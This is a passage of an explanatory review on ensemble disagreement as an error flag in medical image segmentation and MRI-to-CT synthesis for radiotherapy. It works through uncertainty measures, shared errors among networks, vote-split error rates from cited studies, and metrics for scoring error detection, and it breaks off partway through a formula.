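# Ensemble disagreement as an error flag in medical image segmentation and synthesis

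## What do the models disagree about, and what counts as an error?

Ensemble disagreement is the spread in the outputs of several neural networks given the same medical scan. Researchers compute it at every voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) and draw the result as an uncertainty map, hoping that the bright parts coincide with mistakes in the output. They use it for segmentation, which assigns each voxel a label such as bladder, tumour or background, and for image synthesis, which computes one kind of image from another, such as a CT from an MRI. In *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, Jungo and Reyes (2019) argued that measuring uncertainty at each voxel is useful because a person correcting the output could concentrate on the doubtful areas.

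### Where an unnoticed error does harm

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the healthy organs near it, and planning software uses the outlines to calculate how much radiation each organ will receive. Neural networks now draw many of the organ outlines. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust over 18 months. Staff reviewed every automatic outline, but the share they left unchanged rose from 21.5% to about 40%. The users attributed this to more standardised practice and to skipping edits that would not affect treatment. Mason and colleagues suspected that some automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output, also contributed.

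An outlining error can hide the fact that a radiation plan exceeds a dose limit. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) computed the dose to the bladder and rectum in 34 men's radiation plans, once with expert outlines and once with a commercial program's. In one patient, the program left out the part of the rectum next to the high-dose region. The plan exceeded the clinic's limit of 61 Gy for the hottest 2% of the rectum, but the faulty outline made the dose look 4.25 Gy lower than it was, so the plan appeared to pass. The opposite error, in which a sound plan seemed to break a limit, was more common (seven rectum cases and five bladder cases) but less dangerous, because an apparent breach gives someone a reason to check the plan.

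Human review doesn't solve the problem. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied bladder cancer treatment that adapts the plan to new scans. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, they found that the accuracy of physician-checked outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI outlines the physicians started from.

Radiotherapy dose calculations need tissue densities, which come from CT intensities in Hounsfield units (HU; water is 0 and air is -1000). MRI shows soft tissue better but doesn't provide these densities. Image synthesis can supply them by computing a synthetic CT from the MRI, so the patient can skip the CT scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* lists MRI-only prostate radiotherapy among the uses that have become routine at multiple institutions. If the network puts soft tissue where the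 patient has bone, the calculated dose will be wrong, and an MRI-only clinic has no acquired CT to check the synthetic one against.

How much an error in a synthetic CT matters depends on the type of beam. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthRAD2025, a public competition whose organisers recalculated treatment doses on each team's synthetic CTs. They counted the points where the dose matched the one on the real CT, within a combined tolerance of 2% and 2 mm. For the six best MRI-based methods, 98.1 to 98.9% of points matched with photons, but only 79.2 to 84.6% matched with protons, whose dose depends more on the exact density of the tissue along the beam.

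### From several outputs to one

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every label at each voxel, and these probabilities sum to 1. If there is only one structure to outline, the voxel belongs to it with probability $p$ and to the background with probability $1-p$. A synthesis network outputs an intensity in HU at each voxel.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks (its members) that do the same task. Engineers had long used ensembles to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using them to measure uncertainty. The leading approach at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights and is slow and awkward to train. They instead trained five ordinary networks on the same full dataset, each with different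 random starting weights and a different random order of examples. Performance got worse when they gave each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their benchmarks, the method matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats one network's prediction with random units switched off. Many medical ensembles instead train each member on a different part of the data (a cross-validation ensemble).

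The final output is usually the mean. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, for example, average each label's probability over the $M$ members,

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m ,$$

and give the voxel the label with the highest average. For a synthetic CT the same formula averages intensities. The averaging rule has consequences of its own. Five members with probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.62, so the voxel becomes tumour although three of the five favour background. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also point out that averaging the networks' raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, shifts the resulting confidence.

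### Four measures of doubt

Suppose five ensemble members give a voxel probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 of being tumour. The mean is 0.64 and the final label is tumour. How uncertain is that label?

Variance is the average squared distance of the members from their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2 .$$

The variance here is 0.058. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.24 and has the advantage of being on the same scale as the probabilities.

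Entropy of the mean prediction depends only on the average, and measures how far that average is from certainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

The entropy runs from 0 bits, when the mean is 0 or 1, to 1 bit, when the mean is 0.5. For this voxel it is 0.94 bits. With more than two labels, the sum has one term per label.

Mutual information subtracts from that figure the entropy that the members have on their own:

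$$MI = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The five members' predictions have an average entropy of 0.75 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than the entropy of their averaged prediction. This difference would be zero if all the members gave the same probability, even an uncertain one. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2022) compute these three measures from a five-member ensemble of tumour-segmentation networks in *Exploring Structure-Wise Uncertainty for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*.

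The vote split labels each member's output as tumour if $p_m$ is at least 0.5 and as background otherwise, then counts the labels. Here, four outputs are tumour and one is background. The formula $q(1-q)$ measures the split, where $q$ is the share of votes for tumour, and gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) applies this formula to repeated samples from a single generative model, and the arithmetic is the same for an ensemble.

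The measures can rank voxels quite differently, as three more invented voxels show.

| Member probabilities of tumour | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Votes for tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.058 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.55 from all five | 0.55 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 3 of 5 |
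| 0.02 from all five | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

Where all five members output 0.55, each gives nearly even odds, yet variance, mutual information and the vote split all indicate perfect agreement. Oguz, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* for repeated predictions from one network on slightly altered inputs. To compensate, they averaged the standard deviation map with an entropy map for their 3D models. The voxel with three members at 0.99 and two at 0.01 has nearly the same entropy as the original example, but almost five times the mutual information. If the voxel at 0.02 is tumour, all five members are wrong in the same way (a unanimous error), and all four measures would still be low.

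The choice of uncertainty measure also matters on real scans. For correctly detected lung tumours, Vasiliuk and colleagues correlated each tumour's average uncertainty with how well its predicted outline overlapped the expert's. The strength of the correlation was 0.70 with entropy, 0.49 with mutual information and 0.22 with variance.

Synthesis has no labels to vote on, so disagreement is measured by the spread of the predicted intensities. If five members predict 270, 290, 310, 330 and 350 HU for a voxel in a rib, the output is 310 HU and the standard deviation is 28 HU.

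### Limited knowledge and ambiguous data

The literature usually divides uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. The training data did not determine how the network should handle a case, and more data could in principle help. A patient with transplanted kidneys, one of the outliers Mason and colleagues came across, would be an example if the training set contained few such people. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. Where a tumour fades into the tissue around it, the scan may not contain the information needed to settle the label, and training on more scans of the same kind won't supply it.

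Disagreement is meant to capture the epistemic part. The reasoning is that networks with the same training data should converge where those data were informative and drift apart where they were not. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives the usual bookkeeping: the entropy of the mean (total uncertainty) equals the members' average entropy (aleatoric) plus mutual information (epistemic). Variance has an identity of its own, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts instead:

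$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2 .$$

In the original example, the total variance of 0.230 is the sum of 0.172 from ambiguity and 0.058 from disagreement between the models. The epistemic share is therefore about 25% by variance, compared with about 20% by entropy. By either measure, most of the uncertainty at that voxel is ambiguity, which a map of disagreement alone omits.

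For intensities, the aleatoric part is available only if each member outputs a variance along with its best guess. On a toy curve with 20 noisy points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of the members' guesses alone was a worse estimate of uncertainty than one that included learned variances.

The division is less firm than the equations suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can be classified differently if the researcher chooses another kind of model or other input features. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that a poor-quality image, which seems a clear case of aleatoric uncertainty, can also differ from each member's training data by a different amount and so increase disagreement. With three or more labels, mutual information can also stay low despite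 real disagreement if each member spreads its probability widely but in its own way. High disagreement is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the uncertainty. It may still be good evidence of an error, which researchers can test separately.

### Scoring the output against a reference

Testing whether disagreement flags errors requires a reference, the expert outline or acquired image treated as the truth. In segmentation, a voxel is wrong if its label differs from the reference. It is a false positive if the network marked tumour where the reference has none, and a false negative if the network missed tumour marked in the reference.

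In synthesis the error is the absolute difference in intensity, $|\mathrm{sCT}-\mathrm{CT}|$, which is almost never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold above which it counts as a mistake. Suppose the acquired CT has 420 HU at the rib voxel where the ensemble's output was 310 HU. The error is 110 HU, which is a mistake if the threshold is 100 HU but acceptable if it is 150 HU. The members' standard deviation at that voxel was only 28 HU, which gave little indication of an error that large.

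For a whole scan, the usual segmentation score is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the reference region $B$:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The Dice score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no voxel, so $1-\mathrm{Dice}$ serves as the scan's error. Large structures dominate the score. If a network outlines a 10,000-voxel tumour perfectly and misses a second one of 100 voxels, the Dice score is still 0.995. Dice exaggerates errors in small structures, where a slight slip at the edge removes a large share of the overlap. It can also differ from clinical judgement. Reviewers in the study by Tozuka and colleagues accepted all the automatic prostate outlines as starting points for editing, though only 41.2% of the outlines scored above 0.8.

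The counterpart in synthesis is the mean absolute error, the average of $|\mathrm{sCT}-\mathrm{CT}|$ over all voxels inside the body. The best MRI-based entry in SynthRAD2025 reached 64.8 HU, compared with 309.3 HU for a body filled with water. This average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. It is 64 HU for a scan that is off by 20 HU in 95% of its voxels and by 900 HU in the other 5%, and also for a scan that is off by 64 HU everywhere. Rogowski and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (-0.50) between the mean absolute error and the agreement of the photon dose in the MRI task.

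The reference can be wrong. Tozuka and colleagues used outlines that a senior oncologist had approved for treatment, but caution that these may not be a gold standard because experts draw boundaries differently. For synthetic CT, the reference CT never lines up perfectly with the MRI, so the SynthRAD2025 organisers warped it to fit. They acknowledge that the remaining misalignment may have produced apparent errors, particularly in the chest and abdomen, where organs move. In one head-and-neck patient whose synthetic CT was made from a cone-beam CT (a scan taken at the treatment machine), the air cavities differed between that scan and the reference. The measured error rose there, even though the synthetic image may have matched the patient's anatomy on the day. When the reference is wrong and the ensemble members agree on the correct answer, scoring counts their agreement as a missed error.

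## How often are the models wrong when they agree?

The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer even when the reference is right. Simple algebra shows why no measure of disagreement can detect these errors, and a few studies have counted how often they occur.

### Shared errors leave the variance unchanged

Suppose $M$ members predict intensities $x_1,\dots,x_M$ for a voxel whose true intensity is $t$, and let $\bar x$ be their mean. A member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

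$$x_m-t=(x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x-t).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(x_m-t)^2=(x_m-\bar x)^2+2(x_m-\bar x)(\bar x-t)+(\bar x-t)^2 .$$

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because the members' distances above and below their own mean cancel out. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_m-t)^2=(\bar x-t)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2 .$$

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The variance doesn't depend on the true value $t$. Shifting every prediction by the same amount can change the error without changing the variance.

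In a hypothetical example, five ensemble members predict 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 HU for a muscle voxel that measures 50 HU on the acquired CT. Their mean is exactly right and their variance is 50. For a dense bone voxel that measures 900 HU, the same members predict 290, 295, 300, 305 and 310 HU. The variance is again 50, but the mean is 600 HU too low. Disagreement accounts for only 50 of the members' average squared error of 360,050. An uncertainty map would show both voxels in the same shade. A synthetic CT could contain errors like this if every member underestimated bone.

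Subtracting the variance from both sides of the identity shows that, if the members' average error is fixed, the mean prediction is more accurate when the members disagree more. This is why ensembles improve accuracy. It also means that disagreement can serve as a warning only if, from one voxel to the next, the members' average error rises by more than their variance does.

That does happen when the errors are mostly random. Suppose each prediction is the truth, plus a bias $b$ common to all members, plus an independent random deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the mean is then

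$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The spread of the predictions estimates $\sigma^2$, and therefore the second term. At the bone voxel, it would suggest that the mean is off by about 3.5 HU, but it can't be used to estimate the size of $b$.

### What a shared cause does to a vote

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose five members each mislabel 10% of the voxels and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only where at least three members happen to err together:

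$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5=0.0086 .$$

The last term is the chance that all five models are wrong, which is one in 100,000. The majority mislabels 0.86% of voxels, and only about one in 850 of those errors is unanimous.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a mistake repeated throughout the training labels, makes all five members wrong on the same 5% of voxels. Each member's total error stays at 10% if it also errs independently on 5.3% of the remaining voxels. The majority is then wrong on 5.13% of voxels, with 5% from the common cause and 0.13% from coincidence.

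| | Independent errors | Common cause on 5% of voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels each member gets wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Voxels the majority gets wrong | 0.86% | 5.13% |
| Share of majority errors that are unanimous | 0.12% | 97.5% |
| Error rate where all five agree | 0.002% | 6.5% |
| Error rate where the vote is split | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Each member has the same accuracy in both cases, so testing the members one at a time would not reveal the difference. With the common cause, a map of disagreement would be misleading, because voxels with split votes would be labeled correctly more often than voxels with unanimous votes.

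Both calculations assume that every voxel unaffected by the common cause is equally hard, but difficulty varies in real scans. Along a blurred edge, each member may have close to an even chance of being wrong, so the members often disagree and the majority is often wrong. Disagreement can therefore flag many real errors. The number it misses depends on what the members have in common.

### What the members have in common

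The most obvious cause of shared errors is shared training data. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) tested six public anatomy-segmentation models on 18 chest CTs from four patients. Four of the models made serious errors in the ribs and vertebrae, such as fusing several vertebrae or giving one the wrong number. All four were trained on the same public dataset, which has known faults in its vertebra labels. The fifth model's developers refined that dataset's labels before training on it, and the sixth model was trained on other scans. Neither model made drastic errors in the vertebrae. This points to the labels as the cause, although the models also differed in other ways.

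The four models shared a weakness, but their errors weren't identical. At one vertebra, three included parts of its neighbours, while the fourth fused it with others. This large disagreement led the researchers to the problem. A shared weakness produces a unanimous error only if it pushes every model towards the same wrong label. Giebeler and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such an error, since the models would appear to agree perfectly.

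Members can also share labelling habits, even when no one has made a mistake. In the chest scans, four models disagreed over the definition of the heart, because one left out the large vessels that the other three included. Overlap with the region common to all four was only 0.75 to 0.90, but it rose above 0.95 when the researchers removed that model. An ensemble trained entirely on one definition would not show this disagreement, and all its members would be wrong at a hospital that used another.

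Networks that share an architecture can also make the same mistakes. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) used 1,248 colonoscopy images, all showing a polyp. Their main network returned an empty outline for 202 of them. A second network with the same architecture and training data, but a different random start, also returned nothing on at least 130 of those 202 images. A network with a different architecture returned nothing on only 25 of them. It may have marked the wrong area on some of the others, but an ensemble that included it would still have shown disagreement. The networks also differed in pretraining (earlier training on other images), so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

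Finally, the image may lack information that every model needs. Tumours of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, have low contrast on CT, and doctors often consult an MRI when they outline them. Networks that receive only the CT lack the detail the MRI would have added, so they may well make similar errors.

Models can also make the same mistake when structures look alike. In *Ensembling Low Precision Models for Binary Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues studied the internal carotid artery on neck CT, where only its position distinguishes it from the external carotid. They trained twelve networks from different random starts on different random subsets of the data. The false positives of two networks overlapped by 0.64 on average, where 1 means identical. Independent errors would hardly have overlapped, because the artery and its look-alikes fill only a small part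 of the image. When the researchers trained the networks to mark too much, each to a different degree, the overlap fell to 0.52.

More elaborate ways of combining the outputs don't remove the problem. STAPLE, a widely used algorithm, estimates how reliable each rater is and weights its votes accordingly, but it assumes that raters err independently. Giebeler's team gave this as one reason for not using it. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) also warns that algorithms run on the same image may fail in the same way.

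### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, put a number on this dependence. They counted an image as a failure for a model if its Dice score fell in roughly the lowest third of all the scores in the comparison. They then calculated $\rho$, the average correlation between the failures of different models. An ensemble of $M$ members has an effective size of

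$$M_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size is $M$ if the failures are uncorrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same images.

For sets of four models, each built on a different pretrained network, the average effective size ranged from 1.56 for colon polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc at the back of the eye. The team also trained a five-model cross-validation ensemble to outline the optic cup (the hollow in the disc), using nnU-Net, a pipeline that configures itself for each dataset. The ensemble's effective size was 1.26, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.74.

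The scores are correlated partly because some images are hard for every model. But even after adjustment for each image's difficulty, models that shared a pretrained network had more similar scores than models that didn't. Their errors also overlapped more within each image, by 0.34 to 0.44 on the Dice scale in the four tasks where Choi and colleagues measured this.

Models built from different pretrained networks may still not fail independently, because further training can make their failures more alike. For the optic cup, four models had an average effective size of 2.42 when the pretrained networks were kept fixed and only a small output layer was trained. Retraining the whole networks on the task reduced this to between 1.65 and 1.75. For polyps, the effective size was already low with the networks fixed, and retraining hardly changed it.

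These figures describe whole 2D images and use a relative definition of failure, so they can't be converted into the share of voxels that all members get wrong. Measuring that share requires counting the members' votes at each voxel.

### Error rates by vote split

Mei, Lei and colleagues (2021) did so in *Automatic Segmentation of Gross Target Volume of Nasopharynx Cancer* for six networks that outline the tumour on CT. The networks had the same architecture, but two trained on patches from the head alone, two on patches from the head and neck, and two on patches from the entire scan. The researchers used 40 patients for training and 10 for testing.

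With six votes and two possible labels, a voxel has one of four levels of agreement. The second column of the table shows what the error rate would be if a label's share of the votes equaled its probability of being right.

| Vote | Error rate if vote share were probability | Measured error rate, average | Range over the 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 0% | 0.42% | 0.14–0.93% |
| 5–1 | 17% | 33% | 23–45% |
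| 4–2 | 33% | 46% | 29–55% |
| 3–3 | 50% | 58% | 20–86% |

The error rate was almost eighty times higher when one model dissented than when all of them agreed, so disagreement helped identify errors. But the vote share overstated the ensemble's reliability. When the models split 5–1, the output was wrong about twice as often as the vote share implied.

The order of the averages also did not hold in some patients. In patient 10, the ensemble's label was wrong at 20% of voxels with a 3–3 vote and 34% of those with a 5–1 vote, and patient 8 showed a similar reversal. In patient 4, the label was wrong at 86% of voxels with a 3–3 vote, so the opposite label would usually have been right. The ensemble's average probably favored the wrong label throughout the disputed region, since random errors would not produce such a lopsided result.

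The error rate for unanimous votes is only 0.42% partly because Mei and colleagues counted voxels in a box around the whole head, and most of those voxels are far from the tumour and easy to label. A low rate can still produce many errors when it applies to nearly every voxel. If 1% of the voxels in the box had split votes, and 40% of those were wrong, about half of all errors would come from unanimous votes. If 5% had split votes, about 17% of errors would. The paper doesn't report the actual share of voxels with split votes.

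In a second study from the same group, *Automatic Segmentation of Organs-at-Risk from Head-and-Neck CT*, Lei, Mei and colleagues (2021) outlined 22 organs with six networks that differed in how they rescaled the CT intensities and in the penalty for errors during training. They again trained on 40 scans and tested on 10. They reported separate error rates for voxels the ensemble labelled as organ and as background.

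| Ensemble's label | Error rate where all six agree | Error rate where the vote is split |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | nearly 20% | above 65% |
| Background | close to 0% | mostly below 35% when two labels compete |

Disagreement was therefore a better sign of error inside the predicted organs, where about two in three disputed voxels were wrong, than in the background, where most were correct. The ensemble evidently tended to include too much when its members disagreed. Its weighting may have contributed. For each organ, the members with the best validation scores counted up to five times as much as the weakest, so two members could overrule the other four.

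Inside the predicted organs, almost one voxel in five was wrong even though all six networks agreed on it. Tiny structures probably contribute to this. The optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, had a Dice score below 0.6 with every network in the comparison. Differences in labelling style may matter too. Lei and colleagues later combined scans from three sources and found that the annotators had outlined the optic nerves and chiasm in visibly different ways.

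The models were unanimous on slightly more than half of the mislabelled voxels, so a reviewer who corrected every disputed voxel would still leave those errors in place. This result comes from only ten scans and one kind of ensemble, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

The polyp results give a similar proportion for whole images. Gupta and Singla evaluated agreement on 1,223 of their images, excluding the 25 on which the main network and the one with the different architecture both marked nothing. They counted a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. The main network failed on 236 images, and on 130 of these (55%) its twin also returned an empty outline. When both networks marked something, the failure rate was 4.8%.

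A map of disagreement would be blank for those 130 images. The researchers flagged all 130 by defining two empty outlines as zero agreement. This rule could not raise false alarms on their test set because every image had a polyp. In an actual colonoscopy, most frames have none, so the rule would constantly raise them.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail to flag missed structures. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that confident misses vary little between ensemble members trained on different parts of the data. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests failure detection only on structures that its networks predicted, because the structures they missed carry no uncertainty.

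### Reading an agreement contour

Votes can also be drawn as outlines, which are easier than a coloured map to compare with a clinician's work. *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation* (Riani, Ubeira-Gabellini and colleagues, 2026) does this for the clinical target volume in breast radiotherapy, the tissue that should receive the full dose. The team trained six models on 861 patients' CTs from one hospital, kept the four best, and applied them to 100 later patients.

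The 25% contour encloses every voxel that at least one of the four models includes in the target, and the 100% contour encloses only those that all four include. The models disagree on every voxel between the two contours. The volume of this region averaged 123 cubic centimetres (median 100, standard deviation 81). The models disagreed most at the outer side of the breast and at its upper and lower ends.

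The percentages on these lines are shares of models, although the paper calls the lines isoprobability contours. The nasopharynx results show that the share of models that agree can be far from the probability that they are right. The 100% contour marks where all four models agree, and they may all be wrong there.

Comparing the contours with the clinician's outline gives a measure of how often they were. Tissue inside the 100% contour but outside the clinician's outline is a unanimous false positive. Tissue inside the clinician's outline but outside the 25% contour is a unanimous false negative. By the formulas in the paper, the false positives amounted to no more than about 7% of the clinician's volume in 90% of the patients, and the false negatives to no more than about 10%. The corresponding limit for the two combined was 14%. (The paper's verbal definitions reverse the subtraction in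 both formulas, but its summary of the two measures, as what falls outside the band between the contours, fits the formulas.)

These figures leave out one of the hardest parts of the task, which is finding the target's upper and lower limits. One of the four models needs a box around the target, and Riani and colleagues derived that box from the clinician's own outline. For a fair comparison, they cropped the other models' predictions to the same top and bottom slices. Before cropping, the models' upper limit typically differed from the clinician's by 0.6 to 1.35 cm, and the lower limit by more. The count excludes any error that all four models made beyond those slices.

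The reference itself is uncertain because the target is meant to include microscopic disease that CT can't show. Clinicians therefore draw the target's edge partly by convention, and the models learned the conventions of a single hospital. When all four models and the clinician put the edge in the same place, the models have reproduced that hospital's practice, but tumour cells could still lie beyond the edge.

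## How is error flagging scored, and where should the threshold be set?

A vote among six networks can split in only four ways, but variance and entropy are continuous, so using them to flag errors requires a warning threshold, the value above which a voxel needs review. A clinic would apply this threshold to every new scan. Researchers also set an error threshold, the deviation from the reference above which an output counts as wrong, but they need it only when testing the disagreement map. The choice of either threshold can determine whether the same map appears useful.

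### Most warnings are false when errors are rare

Suppose a scan has 1,000,000 voxels and the network mislabels 10,000 of them. If a warning threshold catches 80% of the errors and flags only 5% of the correct voxels, it flags 8,000 wrong voxels and 49,500 correct ones, so only about 14% of the flagged voxels are wrong.

Raising or lowering the threshold changes the balance. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

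| Warning threshold | Errors caught (recall) | Correct voxels flagged | Voxels to review | Flagged voxels that are wrong (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 14,900 | 34% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 57,500 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 207,500 | 4.6% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct voxels flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.94.

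The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. It measures the average share of flagged voxels that are wrong as the threshold falls and more errors are flagged. For the same three settings, it is only about 0.24. This is far better than the 0.01 expected from guessing, which equals the error rate, but a reviewer would still spend most of the time on correct voxels.

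Easy background inflates the AUROC. Adding 1,000,000 voxels of air around the patient, all correctly labelled and less uncertain than anything else in the scan, raises the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.97, although nothing inside the patient has changed. The AUPRC stays the same. The effect can be large in practice. In *QU-BraTS*, Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021) put healthy background at 99.9% of voxels in brain-tumour segmentation. They warn that the accuracy of a network's confident voxels, another common measure, therefore mostly describes the background.

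The AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets because its chance level equals the proportion of pixels that are wrong. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee measured the disagreement of five networks on photographs of skin lesions and on breast ultrasound. The AUPRC was 0.35 for skin and 0.31 for ultrasound, but 3.2% of the pixels were wrong in the skin images and 5.6% in the ultrasound images. The AUPRC was therefore about eleven times the chance level for skin and between five and six times the chance level for ultrasound.

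Jungo and Reyes proposed a simpler measure, the uncertainty-error overlap. It is the Dice score between the flagged voxels and the wrong ones, and it leaves out correct, unflagged voxels, so extra air can't raise it. In the table above, the overlap is 0.40 at the high threshold, 0.24 at the medium one and 0.09 at the low one. The high threshold has the best overlap but misses half the errors, so a clinic that chose its threshold by overlap could end up with an unsafe one. Jungo and Reyes compared methods using each one's best threshold. Their ensemble of ten networks reached 0.43 on both brain tumours and skin lesions, and no other method did noticeably better.

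### How large must an error be to count?

Correlation needs no warning threshold. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from -1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether the more uncertain voxels tend to have the larger errors. Take six invented voxels from a synthetic CT:

| Voxel | Standard deviation of the members (HU) | Error (HU) |
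|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 300 |
| D | 30 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 80 |
| F | 50 | 120 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.66, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.10 because of voxel C, where the ensemble members nearly agree on a value that is 300 HU off. The size of that error strongly affects the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation uses only its rank as the largest of the six errors.

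Researchers often turn the error into a yes-or-no label first, and then the result depends on the error threshold:

| Error threshold | Voxels that count as wrong | Pearson correlation with the standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 HU | C, D, E, F | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 100 HU | C, F | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 200 HU | C | -0.27 | 0.40 |

As the error threshold rises, the same disagreement map goes from flagging errors perfectly to doing worse than chance. With other data, its score could rise with the threshold instead, if the ensemble members disagreed most where the errors were largest. A score at one error threshold is therefore a poor guide to how well the map flags errors of other sizes.

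In segmentation, the equivalent choice is whether to count every wrong label or only those beyond a set distance from the reference outline. When Paul and colleagues counted only errors more than two pixels from that outline, the AUPRC of ensemble disagreement on skin images fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Part of the fall occurs because these errors are rarer, which lowers the AUPRC expected by chance.

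Error estimates can also rank images well but be badly wrong about the number of errors. Paul and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where the segmentation was wrong, and added up its predictions to estimate the number of wrong pixels in each image. The Spearman correlation with the true number was 0.74 for skin images, but in the tenth of images with the most errors, the estimate was typically 58% of the true number. The ranking would help a reviewer decide which images to open first, but the estimates would understate how much work to expect in the worst ones.

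### Removing the doubtful voxels

Another way to test a map is to remove the most uncertain voxels step by step and recalculate the score on the rest, which produces a sparsification plot. A retention curve is similar, but usually replaces the removed voxels with reference labels, as if an expert had corrected them. If uncertainty is highest where the errors are, the score improves quickly at first.

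Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, extended retention curves from voxels to whole lesions and patients, partly because calibration, the match between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, has no explicit definition at those scales. A segmentation network gives each voxel's label a probability, which can be compared with whether the label is right, but it doesn't predict a patient's Dice score, which is a graded measure of overlap rather than a right-or-wrong outcome.

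Rathore, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Cerebrovascular Segmentation*, removed uncertain voxels from MRI segmentations of the brain's blood vessels. They trained three copies of a network and built each ensemble member by choosing each layer at random from one of the three. They measured uncertainty as the variance across 20 members. On one set of scans from outside the training data, removing all voxels with a variance above 0.0001 raised the average clDice, a variant of the Dice score that compares vessels along their centrelines, from 78 to 91 out of 100. The best threshold differed between images, and they expected that a radiologist would have to set it by hand.

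A variance of 0.0001 is a standard deviation of one percentage point, so this threshold removes voxels on which the members barely differ. Some of the removed voxels were probably correct, and the paper doesn't report how many. The gain shows that errors were concentrated among the uncertain voxels, but not how much work it would take to review them.

Rathore and colleagues also suggest relabelling uncertain vessel voxels as background, which needs no reviewer. This deletes real vessels along with false ones. Jungo and Reyes worked out when such a trade improves the Dice score. Let $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ be the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and let $TP_u$ and $FP_u$ be the uncertain voxels among the positives. Deleting the uncertain positives helps only if

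$$\frac{FP_u}{TP_u}>\frac{TP+FP+FN}{TP}.$$

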